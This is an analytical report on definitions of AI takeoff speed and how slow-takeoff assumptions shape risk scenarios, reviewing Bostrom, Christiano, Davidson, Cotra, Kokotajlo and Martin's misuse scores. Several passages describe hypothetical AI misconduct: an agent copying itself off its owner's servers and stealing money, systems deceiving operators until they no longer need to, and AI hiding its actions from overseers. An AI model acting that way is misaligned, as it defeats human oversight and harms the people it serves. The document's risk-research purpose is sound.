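# Slow-takeoff assumptions in AI risk scenarios and how they change the conclusions

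## What AI takeoff is and how risk scenarios use it

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The term is also commonly used for the period in which AI's effects on the world go from modest to overwhelming. Nobody knows how long takeoff will last, or whether it will happen at all. People who write about the dangers of AI therefore have to assume a length, and the dangers they list depend heavily on that assumption. Those who assume several years write about terrorists with AI assistants, arms races between states, and governments that use AI to entrench themselves, while those who assume a few weeks write mostly about whether a single AI system's makers can control it, because there is little time for anything else to happen. The assumption often takes up only a line or two near the start, so readers can easily forget that the list of dangers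 depends on it.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a February 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra traces a wide range of disagreements to this one quantity. A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably impose its will on everyone else if that lead translates into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but probably can't if it translates into only six months' worth of better weapons. The risk of extinction also depends on this quantity, because AI systems that turn against people are far more dangerous if they can quickly invent both a plague and the machinery they would need to survive without us. So does the case for slowing AI down, since a delay would help much more if it gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrived.

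There is a little direct evidence that the assumed lead time changes what people recommend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes war games from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much warning they thought they had. The report presents the two influences together, so it is hard to say how much of the variation came from lead time alone.

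### The main terms

Takeoff usually refers to the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program that beats every human doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. An AI would be superintelligent if it could out-argue the best trial lawyers, design better chips than the best engineers, and outperform the best people in most other professions.

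Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy defined the term in 2016, and forecasters often take it to mean a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth. Growth rising from 3 to 30 percent a year would cut the time an economy takes to double from about 23 years to under three. Because the term is defined by effects, AI could in principle be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by doing ordinary office work at almost no cost.

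Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Partial versions already exist. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the system as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The version that matters for takeoff is one in which AI does all or nearly all of the research and development.

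A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it relative to the competition, so a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry also suggests that dominating others may be much harder than gaining the ability to destroy them. For example, several states can now devastate their rivals with nuclear weapons, but none of them rules the world.

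A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident that makes a larger danger plain. For example, an AI agent might copy itself off its owner's servers, steal money to rent more computers, and knock out a hospital network for a week before engineers shut it down. People would be frightened and still able to act against the larger danger.

That last condition fails in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people would not be one if the survivors rebuilt.

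### When takeoff starts and how fast it goes

Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the field's word for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In one hypothetical scenario, AGI arrives in 2028, each later generation of AI is a moderate improvement on the last, and superintelligence arrives in 2038. In another, a laboratory builds AGI in March 2045 and has superintelligence by June. AGI arrives seventeen years earlier in the first scenario, but takeoff lasts about forty times as long.

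By 2033, a voter in the early world has lived with human-level AI for five years. She has watched it take over jobs and has probably seen someone misuse it, and her government has had time to pass bad laws and replace them. A voter in the late world has had seventeen more years to read about AGI, but she has no experience of it until it arrives, and then she has only one spring to get used to it.

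In the Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about extinction expect AGI very soon but think it will be a very long time before AI transforms anything. She adds that people with the shortest timelines often mean something fairly mild by "AGI", so they date its arrival earlier and forecast a longer takeoff than they would under a stronger definition. Sarma and colleagues note that even a forecast as aggressive as *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. That widely read scenario, published in April 2025, runs from the AI systems of that time to AI-automated research within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, treats timelines and takeoff speeds as separate quantities and says his group monitors the evidence on both (Kokotajlo 2026).

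Takeoff speed and the arrival date of AGI are probably related, though it isn't obvious how. Cotra expects a slower takeoff if AGI comes later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues nearly the opposite, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, partly because few companies are at the frontier now and coordination should be easier than it will be later. Both could be right. If AI research is hard, that would delay AGI and also slow the progress that follows, whereas the coordination argument depends on how many parties would have to agree to go slowly.

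### How a risk scenario works

A risk scenario consists of fixed background premises, a causal story that leads from them to a harm, and a rating of how likely the story is and how bad the harm would be.

In one invented scenario, it is 2031, and AI has been about as good as a competent professional at most desk work for three years, improving steadily. A criminal group spends eighteen months using a stolen AI model to find weaknesses in the software that runs a country's power stations, then switches the stations off in January. The scenario's author gives this a 3 percent chance of happening and estimates that it would kill tens of thousands of people.

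If takeoff instead lasts six weeks, the group doesn't get the eighteen months it needed, during which it would have a model good enough to help and defenders would have nothing far better. The 3 percent is therefore conditional on a slow takeoff. Estimating the overall chance of the attack also requires the probability of a slow takeoff and the chance of the attack without one.

Careful authors state premises of this kind openly. Sarma and colleagues, for example, say that they largely assume continued investment and improvement in AI. They name several things that could break this assumption, such as a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash, and say that they do not explore what would happen if it failed. Authors should state their assumptions about takeoff speed just as openly, so that readers can discount the conclusions accordingly.

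RAND defends writing scenarios with uncertain premises by pointing out that defence planners do this all the time. They prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because the war is plausible, would matter enormously, and takes a long time to prepare for. This is a good reason to write scenarios, but not to read a collection of them as a forecast. Hendrycks and colleagues, who illustrate each of their risks with a short fictional story, warn that some of the catastrophes they outline are more likely than others and that some are incompatible with each other. Two incompatible scenarios can both deserve preparation, but readers can't simply add a rating that assumes a slow takeoff to one that assumes a fast takeoff.

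### Misuse, takeover and structural harm

The dangers in these scenarios fall into three broad categories. Misuse risk comes from what people choose to do with AI that obeys them. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce it with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. The worry is that AI will give groups like this skills they could not otherwise get. In one 2022 experiment, researchers took an AI system for designing medicines, which normally penalised toxic molecules, and made it reward them instead. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Misuse also includes a president or company executive seizing power with the help of obedient AI.

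Takeover risk is the danger from AI systems that gain power against the wishes of the people who run them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A system might pursue a badly chosen objective to an extreme, its goals might drift as its surroundings change, or it might acquire power because power helps with almost any goal. It might also deceive its operators by appearing to be under control until it no longer needs to.

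Structural harm is harder to picture, because nobody intends it and no machine has to malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, illustrate it with the railways of 1914. On one prominent but disputed account, Europe's interlocking train schedules forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into the First World War even though the trains ran as designed. AI might similarly undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it possible to track hidden submarines and missiles, even a state that wanted only to defend itself would have a reason to escalate first in a crisis, and the resulting war might not involve AI weapons.

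Their test for a structural risk is whether the danger would stay about the same if any one person behaved better. Some cases that look like another kind of risk meet this test. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. The families of risk therefore overlap, and other writers divide them differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe have a category for accidents in general, of which an AI takeover would be a very large example, while Hendrycks and colleagues give careless organisations a category of their own.

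Misuse and structural harm mostly require a period in which people still make the decisions, because criminals need time to get the technology and learn to use it, and rival states need time to react to each other. This helps explain the long list of dangers in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). The paper imagines AI compressing a century of technological progress into a few years. AI takeover is one of its ten kinds of challenge, and others include new weapons, the concentration of power, the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. The paper argues against an "all or nothing" view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that everything depends on whether AI shares our goals. That view is much easier to hold if the same progress takes days instead of years.

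### A short history of the debate

The statistician I. J. Good started the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument describes a feedback loop but doesn't specify how fast the machines would improve.

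In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks debating whether one small team's AI could improve so quickly that the team would race ahead of the world. Their blog posts were later collected in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for AI that very quickly improves its own abilities. Hanson doubted that a small team could get ahead this way. He compared the idea to the career of Douglas Engelbart, whose group built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 the group gave the public its first look at a computer mouse, and also demonstrated video conferencing and hypertext. A few years later it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky thought there was a real possibility that a single project could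 pull ahead, and argued that much depended on how quickly a competitor could use what it produced to improve itself further.

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has a chapter that classifies takeoffs as slow, moderate or fast, with durations ranging from centuries to minutes. Bostrom did not rule out a slow takeoff, but he took the faster kinds seriously.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano restated the gradual view four years later in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected a continuous, widespread acceleration, which he measured by how fast the world economy doubles, rather than a breakthrough inside a small group. He thought weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time AGI exists. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's account of his later dispute with Yudkowsky, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three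 chance, so anyone who assumes a slow takeoff on his authority is ignoring that chance.

Sarma and colleagues find three camps today. Some people expect a gradual takeoff, some expect a rapid one, and others think persistent bottlenecks could delay superintelligence for a decade or more after AI automates research. These labels don't reliably show how long a takeoff would last. The "slow" takeoff that Cotra describes in Planned Obsolescence goes from automated science to an unrecognisable world within years, which would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

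## What counts as a slow takeoff

People measure takeoff speed by elapsed time, the growth of the world economy, the share of human work that AI can do, or the pace of invention. The same future can be slow by one of these measures and fast by another, so "a slow takeoff" means little unless the author defines it.

### Clock time

Bostrom's definition is the simplest. He classified takeoffs by the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, lists his classes as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years), and fast (minutes to days). The length of a takeoff limits what people could do in response. Over thirty years, a parliament could pass a law on AI, find out that it doesn't work, and pass a better one, but in a takeoff that lasts an afternoon, people could rely only on precautions they had already taken.

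A minor defect of the scheme is that it has no category for a takeoff of three weeks. A larger one is that the start and end of a takeoff aren't clearly defined. An AI might write better software than nearly any programmer and still be unable to run a corner shop for a month, and it isn't obvious whether the takeoff has started by then. Bostrom also describes a "strong" superintelligence, far beyond the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Measuring to that point, instead of to AI that beats each human expert individually, could add years to the same takeoff.

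*AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, counts anything that takes "minutes, days, or months" as a hard takeoff, so a takeoff of four months is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. Recent usage is closer to the LessWrong definition. In this report, "fast" means months or less and "slow" means years or more, unless stated otherwise.

### Capability and impact

Bostrom measures takeoff by what AI can do, which may differ a lot from how much AI has changed the world. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, written for Open Philanthropy, defines a separate takeoff for each. Capability takeoff is the speed at which AI systems collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI goes from having a significant effect on the world, such as adding $5 trillion a year to global output, to having a transformative one, such as a tenfold increase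 in economic growth.

Davidson mostly measures capability takeoff by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of surgery counts for more than an hour of data entry. "Readily" means that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computers to replace everyone who does the task now. He measures impact takeoff by the time world economic growth takes to rise from 5 percent a year to 20 percent. Growth last exceeded 5 percent in 2006, so he treats that figure as a sign of something unusual.

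Impact takeoff can be slower or faster than capability takeoff. If regulators and safety worries keep advanced AI out of most workplaces and the barriers come down over several decades, a fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff. If the barriers hold until an AI system seizes control, impact is faster than capability, because AI has almost no effect until then and changes everything at once. Impact also depends on physical limits. In the growth model Davidson uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until there is more equipment or better technology.

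Surveyed experts seem to distinguish between machines outperforming people at every task and the full automation of labour. In a survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second. Wording may explain part of the 69-year gap, since reframing a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

### Christiano's doubling test

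Christiano's definition measures impact. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. The eight-year and two-year versions correspond to about 9 and 41 percent. World growth is now around 3 percent, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be unlike anything in modern economic history. In a passage discussed by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano describes a fast takeoff as growth that goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without a period of 30 percent growth in between.

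People can apply the test only in hindsight, and it gives no result if output never doubles in a year. It also doesn't measure how long the whole process lasts. Davidson restates it as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. He counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast and 2 or less as slow, and his own best guess falls partly between the two. If the ratio is always 2, which was Christiano's best guess in 2017, more than twenty years pass between the end of the last 24-year doubling and the start of the first that takes less than a year. Even with a fast ratio of 4, the wait is seven and a half years.

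To see how the test works, suppose human output is fixed at 1 and AI output triples every year. If AI output is now A, total output will grow from 1 + A to 1 + 3A over the next year. It doubles if 1 + 3A equals 2(1 + A), which happens when A is 1. The first one-year doubling therefore starts when AI output equals human output, and takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling starts, AI output is 1/81 and total output is about 1.012. Total output grows by a factor of about 1.98 over those four years, just short of doubling, so this takeoff narrowly fails the test and counts as fast.

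Now suppose AI output grows 2.5-fold a year instead. The first one-year doubling starts later, when AI output is 2 and the total is 3. Total output has grown about 2.85-fold over the preceding four years, so this takeoff easily counts as slow.

| Years before the first one-year doubling starts | Total output if AI output triples yearly | Growth over the next year | Total output if AI output grows 2.5-fold yearly | Growth over the next year |
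|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.01 | 2% | 1.05 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.04 | 7% | 1.13 | 17% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 20% | 1.32 | 36% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 50% | 1.80 | 67% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 100% | 3.00 | 100% |

In the tripling world, annual growth is 2, 7, 20, 50 and then 100 percent. This is alarming, but more gradual than a jump from 3 percent to 3,000. It counts as a fast takeoff only by a narrow margin. If human output grew by half a percent a year instead of staying fixed, total output would rise by a factor of 2.01 in the four years before the first one-year doubling. The takeoff would then count as slow, though people living through it wouldn't notice the difference.

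The tripling example comes from the discussion of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on GDP until it is about to transform everything. In a reply evidently written by Christiano, he raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. He now puts almost all of that probability on worlds quite close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff and less than 10 percent on a truly abrupt one, so the 40 to 50 percent is not his estimate of the chance of a takeoff lasting weeks.

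He also points out that the example adds human and AI output together. If people and AI systems produce more together than separately, output rises earlier and the takeoff is more likely to count as slow. He thinks it fairly likely that a takeoff would be fast under some ways of valuing AI research and slow under other plausible ones.

### The test and the historical record

Christiano wanted a threshold more abrupt than anything in history. AI Impacts checked whether it was in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020). Using estimates of world output going back thousands of years, the group checked, for each doubling, whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long.

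Before output doubled in a given number of years, it had nearly always already doubled in no more than four times as many years. There are two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when agriculture began, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The period after 1300 AD was nearly a third exception, because output doubled in 300 years after two centuries of decline, but an earlier doubling had taken no more than 1,200 years.

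These exceptions are weak evidence. The estimates came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and the earliest figures seem to rest largely on guesses about population and an assumption that income per person barely changed. For the older exception, AI Impacts had to extrapolate from a few scattered points. In May 2020 it added a note that the spreadsheet behind the analysis was temporarily wrong. Christiano accepted that his claim about precedent was mistaken, though he suspected that later revisions would make the ancient accelerations look less abrupt.

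Growth appears to have accelerated less sharply in better-documented periods. In the data Davidson used, each doubling between 1100 and 1913 took between a half and a third as long as the one before, so even the Industrial Revolution doesn't reach the fourfold threshold. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense might have one or two precedents, but they aren't a sound basis for estimating its probability.

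### What GDP can miss

World output is a convenient measure, but it can miss large changes in technology. Suppose half of what people buy becomes ten times cheaper and the other half stays the same price. A basket of goods that cost $100 now costs $55, so the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If the first half had become ten thousand times cheaper instead, the same income would buy only about twice as much, so measured output would hardly reflect the thousandfold difference between the two technologies.

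Yudkowsky objects that economic growth may not speed up until it is too late. In his exchange with Christiano, he expects growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI system kills everyone. He gives the example of vaccines, which scientists can already design in a day. Regulation and manufacturing take much longer, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour would add almost nothing to GDP.

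Kokotajlo (2020) makes the argument more carefully in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He is concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but the two require different abilities and have different delays. To speed up the whole world economy, companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing political or military power may be quicker, and may be possible with AI that is still very expensive. A system that costs a million dollars a day would be too expensive to replace office workers, but could be well worth the price to a political faction.

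Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world economic growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is loose, and that the point of no return could arrive at the same time as faster growth or years after it. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano remained unconvinced because he expects companies to develop AI products much faster than past products, which would speed up the economy before much better systems exist.

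Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about measurement. He needs to show only that the point of no return might come before economic growth accelerates. Christiano predicts that growth will accelerate first but doesn't show that it must, so growth figures are a poor warning sign.

His replacement is less convincing. He would call a takeoff slower the more it meets five conditions in the period before the point of no return:

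- Smaller AI failures give people a chance to learn before a catastrophic one.
- The important AI systems are diverse, and aren't all variants of one model.
- Many people are seriously worried about the risk.
- Many projects are near the frontier.
- New technology has already made the world strange.

People want to know about these five conditions, and Kokotajlo accepts that the definition isn't precise. But the definition includes the supposed benefits of a slow takeoff. Someone who adopts it can't ask whether a slow takeoff would produce warning shots, because a takeoff without them is less slow by definition. It is better to define speed separately and treat the five conditions as possible consequences of a slow takeoff.

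### Takeoff speed and takeover speed

Takeoff speed is different from takeover speed, which is how quickly AI systems displace human control once they begin to. A slow takeoff can end in a fast takeover, just as the conquest of Mexico took two years but relied on improvements in ships and guns that had taken centuries.

Yudkowsky explains how an AI's behaviour might change suddenly even if its abilities improve smoothly. Suppose AI systems get steadily better at hiding their actions from their operators. A system that can hide 95 percent of its actions would expect to get caught, so it behaves well. A later system that can hide everything no longer has that reason to behave well.

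An AI might also become superintelligent in a month and then spend ten years gaining influence, because it needs people to run power stations and chip factories until it has robots to do so. Kokotajlo describes a milder version in which a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might have stopped it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy. Economic output then doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, so this counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test even though people lost control near the start.

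### Gradual and slow

Many people use "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff without sudden jumps, but continuity doesn't determine how long a takeoff lasts. If AI ability, on some scale, doubled every week in tiny steps, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks without a jump. It could also jump once and then barely improve for twenty years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Davidson expects this kind of takeoff, with AI going from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, and becoming significantly superhuman less than a year later.

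*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (Raemon, 2024) argues that the word "slow" has caused years of confusion on LessWrong and will mislead policymakers. People hear "slow" and assume there is plenty of time. But in a smooth takeoff, early AI systems help build later ones, so the strongest systems might arrive sooner than they would after a sudden breakthrough. Raemon prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

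The complaint about the word "slow" is fair, but a slow takeoff wouldn't necessarily bring AGI sooner. Davidson agrees that earlier AI would bring AGI forward if training AGI takes the same amount of computing in a slow takeoff as in a sharp one. Yudkowsky objects that the amount could differ. People who expect a sharp takeoff often think superintelligence is easier to reach, so on their view it could arrive before smooth progress would have had much effect. Renaming slow takeoff won't settle which kind finishes first, because that depends on how hard superintelligence is to reach.

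### Years of progress per year

In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the Planned Obsolescence post described earlier, Cotra (2026) measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, rather than by GDP or vague labels for intelligence. She starts with the average pace over the last twenty years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in those fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields would make in each calendar year.

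On the fast view, AI improves itself until it is vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology changes little. Centuries of invention then follow in months, weeks or even days. If 300 years of progress took six months, the rate would be 600 years of progress per calendar year. On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own improvement that much until it has also automated the physical work of making chips, machines and power. Physical technology therefore starts to accelerate before AI has fully automated science, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century of progress in a decade, which would be 10 years of progress per calendar year.

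Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical about extinction expect no takeoff at all. On this view, automated science would make research modestly faster, or only prevent a slowdown. The yardstick would then stay near 1, and AGI would be one more invention that keeps rich economies growing at about 2 percent a year.

This measure is easy to understand but hard to apply precisely. It requires estimating how long people would have taken to invent what AI invented instead, and deciding how to average rapid progress in batteries with no progress in spacecraft. It also counts progress only after AI can do all the scientific work, so it misses a decade of upheaval before then unless the graph starts earlier. These faults are tolerable for comparing worldviews, because the difference between 1 and 600 would still be clear despite large measurement errors.

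Cotra suspects that most disagreement about the risk from AI is really disagreement about takeoff speed. This is plausible, but she doesn't test it with a survey. Sarma and colleagues find that people in the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. Different beliefs about takeoff speed could explain this. But two people could also agree that the yardstick will reach 100 and disagree about whether AI systems would want to take power, and measuring batteries wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

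### Fast inside the laboratory, slow outside

The definitions conflict most when AI improves quickly inside a company and spreads slowly outside it. Suppose that in January 2031 AI can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work. One laboratory improves its AI in small steps every few days and has AGI by June and superintelligence by November. Only its staff and a few officials know. The public gets a much weaker version, which hospitals, courts and factories adopt about as quickly as they once adopted computers. For several years physical technology advances only slightly faster than before. World growth reaches 5 percent in 2035, averages 20 percent from 2041 to 2045, and first reaches 100 percent in 2050.

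| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's clock time | Moderate | Five months from AGI to superintelligence |
| LessWrong's wiki entry | Hard | The same five months |
| Davidson's capability takeoff | Fast | Five months from 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks |
| Davidson's impact takeoff | Slow | At least six years from 5 to 20 percent growth |
| Christiano's test | Slow | A four-year doubling ends in 2045, before the first one-year doubling |
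| Continuity | Continuous | Many small steps and no jump |
| Cotra's yardstick | No takeoff at first, slow later | Physical technology accelerates only after some years |
| Kokotajlo's conditions | Mostly fast | One project, little public alarm and no warning shots |

Whether this counts as a slow takeoff depends on the danger being considered. A criminal group outside the laboratory has only the weaker public version, so the takeoff is slow with respect to the danger it poses, and the police have years to adapt. If the danger is that the laboratory's AI escapes control, or that its owners use it to seize power, the important period is the ten months before November 2031, because the orderly growth of the following two decades would come too late to help.

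Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* assumes a "somewhat slow" takeoff, meaning that capability takes off over years and that human organisations, such as governments, companies and criminal groups, remain the main actors throughout. A study of misuse needs both conditions because it has to specify what AI can do and who is in charge. The laboratory example doesn't qualify, because capability takes off in months. A six-year takeoff doesn't qualify either if AI systems are running most ministries and armies on their own behalf by the second year.

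## A misuse study that assumes slow takeoff

In his 2024 report on misuse, Martin rates thirteen ways people could cause a catastrophe with AI that obeys them, and concludes that war is the biggest danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent astronomical amounts of suffering, published the report. Much of the report's evidence about AI dates from 2023. Martin assumes throughout that takeoff is somewhat slow. Some of his ratings would not hold without that assumption, while others would hardly change.

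### The baseline world

Martin assumes that takeoff is slow, which leaves human organisations as the main actors for years, and that misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers don't want) doesn't overshadow misuse. The second assumption could hold because AI systems share human values, can't act on their own, or behave well enough for the time being.

He offers a little evidence for both. When he wrote, companies were selling general-purpose AI that changed how people worked without replacing them, and these systems showed little agency or power-seeking. His point about agency is now dated, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

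The scenarios are set ten to twenty years after the time of writing, in a world that AI has greatly changed. Most jobs involve working with AI, and many white-collar jobs have disappeared. Factories in rich countries run almost without people. Countries that couldn't make use of AI have fallen far behind. Untrained people can't tell a fake video from a real one. Legislatures can't keep up with the changes. The leading military powers have built vast arsenals of autonomous weapons. Most people expect superintelligence within a decade, if not a few years.

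This world is therefore close to superintelligence. Martin says that in most of his scenarios, AI that could take over either already exists or is very close. In the baseline, only the premise about misalignment prevents an AI takeover before the terrorists or generals act.

Martin also uses "misuse" in a broader sense than usual, to cover any catastrophe that results mainly from human decisions, including careless ones. In several of his scenarios nobody intends harm, and other writers would call these structural risks.

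### The survey behind the categories

Martin built his categories from a survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran in August 2020, which he misdates to 2019. They wrote to 135 researchers at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. They asked each researcher to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely it was that each of five scenarios, or something else, was the cause.

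Three of the five scenarios were takeovers. In one, a single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. In another, many AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough. In the third, AI systems pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some of their influence over the future. The other two scenarios were a war between humans that AI made possible or worse, and deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

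The researchers as a group did not favour any one scenario. The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five scenarios and 20 percent for "other". The means were higher, at 15 to 18 percent for each scenario and 25 percent for "other".

Accounts of these results differ because some use medians and others use means. Martin adds up medians and attributes about 40 percent of the probability to war, misuse and "other". But the six medians add up to only 70 to 83 percent, so his figure understates the share of those three. The means add up to about 100 percent, with 26 percent for war and misuse together and 25 percent for "other", which leaves about half for the three takeover scenarios. The true share for takeover is probably a little higher, because some of the "other" answers described variations on takeover.

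Individual researchers disagreed a lot. Every scenario got a probability of 70 percent or more from at least one researcher, while 64 percent of researchers gave three or more scenarios at most 10 percent each. They also weren't confident in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as people are about a fair die). Martin reports this as 2 out of 7, which is slightly wrong because the seven-point scale ends at 6.

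*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten post on the survey's unpublished full paper, reports that the median researcher put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, although these researchers had made AI risk their career. Respondents also tended to worry about their own field. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to alignment failures, with a gap of very roughly 15 percent against 10.

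The post also calls it surprising that war and misuse didn't score higher, since people could use AI to kill everyone before the more futuristic dangers arrive. This is reasonable, but it assumes that AI will be able to help with mass murder some time before it can take over. A slow takeoff guarantees that gap. The survey didn't assume one, as Martin does, so its respondents could give fast takeoffs as much weight as they liked. Since entering the field, though, 69 percent of them had lowered their probability for the fastest scenario, a single hostile AI system, perhaps because they had come to think something else would happen first.

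Martin read all the written descriptions of "other" scenarios, which included breakdowns of automated infrastructure, slow erosion of values and institutions, and automated systems that interact badly. He kept war as a category, widened misuse into a category called decay, and added one for totalitarianism. He also has a category for futures that look acceptable but lose a great deal of value, for instance because AI systems suffer in large numbers. He doesn't score these futures because their severity depends too much on moral philosophy.

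### The scores

Martin tells a short story for each scenario and gives it two scores from 1 to 10. Plausibility is how likely the story is, given the baseline world. Severity is how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe if it happens, with 10 meaning certain. He acknowledges that both scores are intuitive and intends them as a guide to what deserves more research.

| Scenario | Category | What happens | Plausibility | Severity |
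|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned Metrics | Decay | Many companies rush out unreliable AI, and its errors spread through society | 7 | 2 |
| Monolithic Monopoly | Decay | One AI company captures its regulators and covers up the harm it does | 6 | 3 |
| Cascading Collapse | Decay | A computer virus brings down a heavily automated economy | 4 | 4 |
| Heaven on Earth | Decay | People withdraw into addictive virtual worlds | 3 | 4 |
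| Hell on Earth | Decay | AI propaganda spreads ideologies that glorify suffering | 2 | 8 |
| 21st Century Visigoths | Decay | Small groups get cheap AI-designed weapons, and one releases a pandemic | 5 | 8 |
| 2084 | Totalitarianism | China gains a long lead in AI and conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| Silent Strings | Totalitarianism | A coalition spreads a totalitarian ideology through trade and propaganda | 3 | 5 |
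| Freedom in Security | Totalitarianism | Democracies adopt temporary mass surveillance and never end it | 3 | 4 |
| Let Them Eat Cake | Totalitarianism | Automation leaves most people without work or political power | 6 | 4 |
| Authoritarian Pivotal Act | Totalitarianism | A company secretly builds an obedient superintelligence and takes over | 3 | 4 |
| The 60 Second War | War | The United States and China fight with AI-designed superweapons | 4 | 9 |
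| Catalytic Conflict | War | A faulty AI monitoring system sets off a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |

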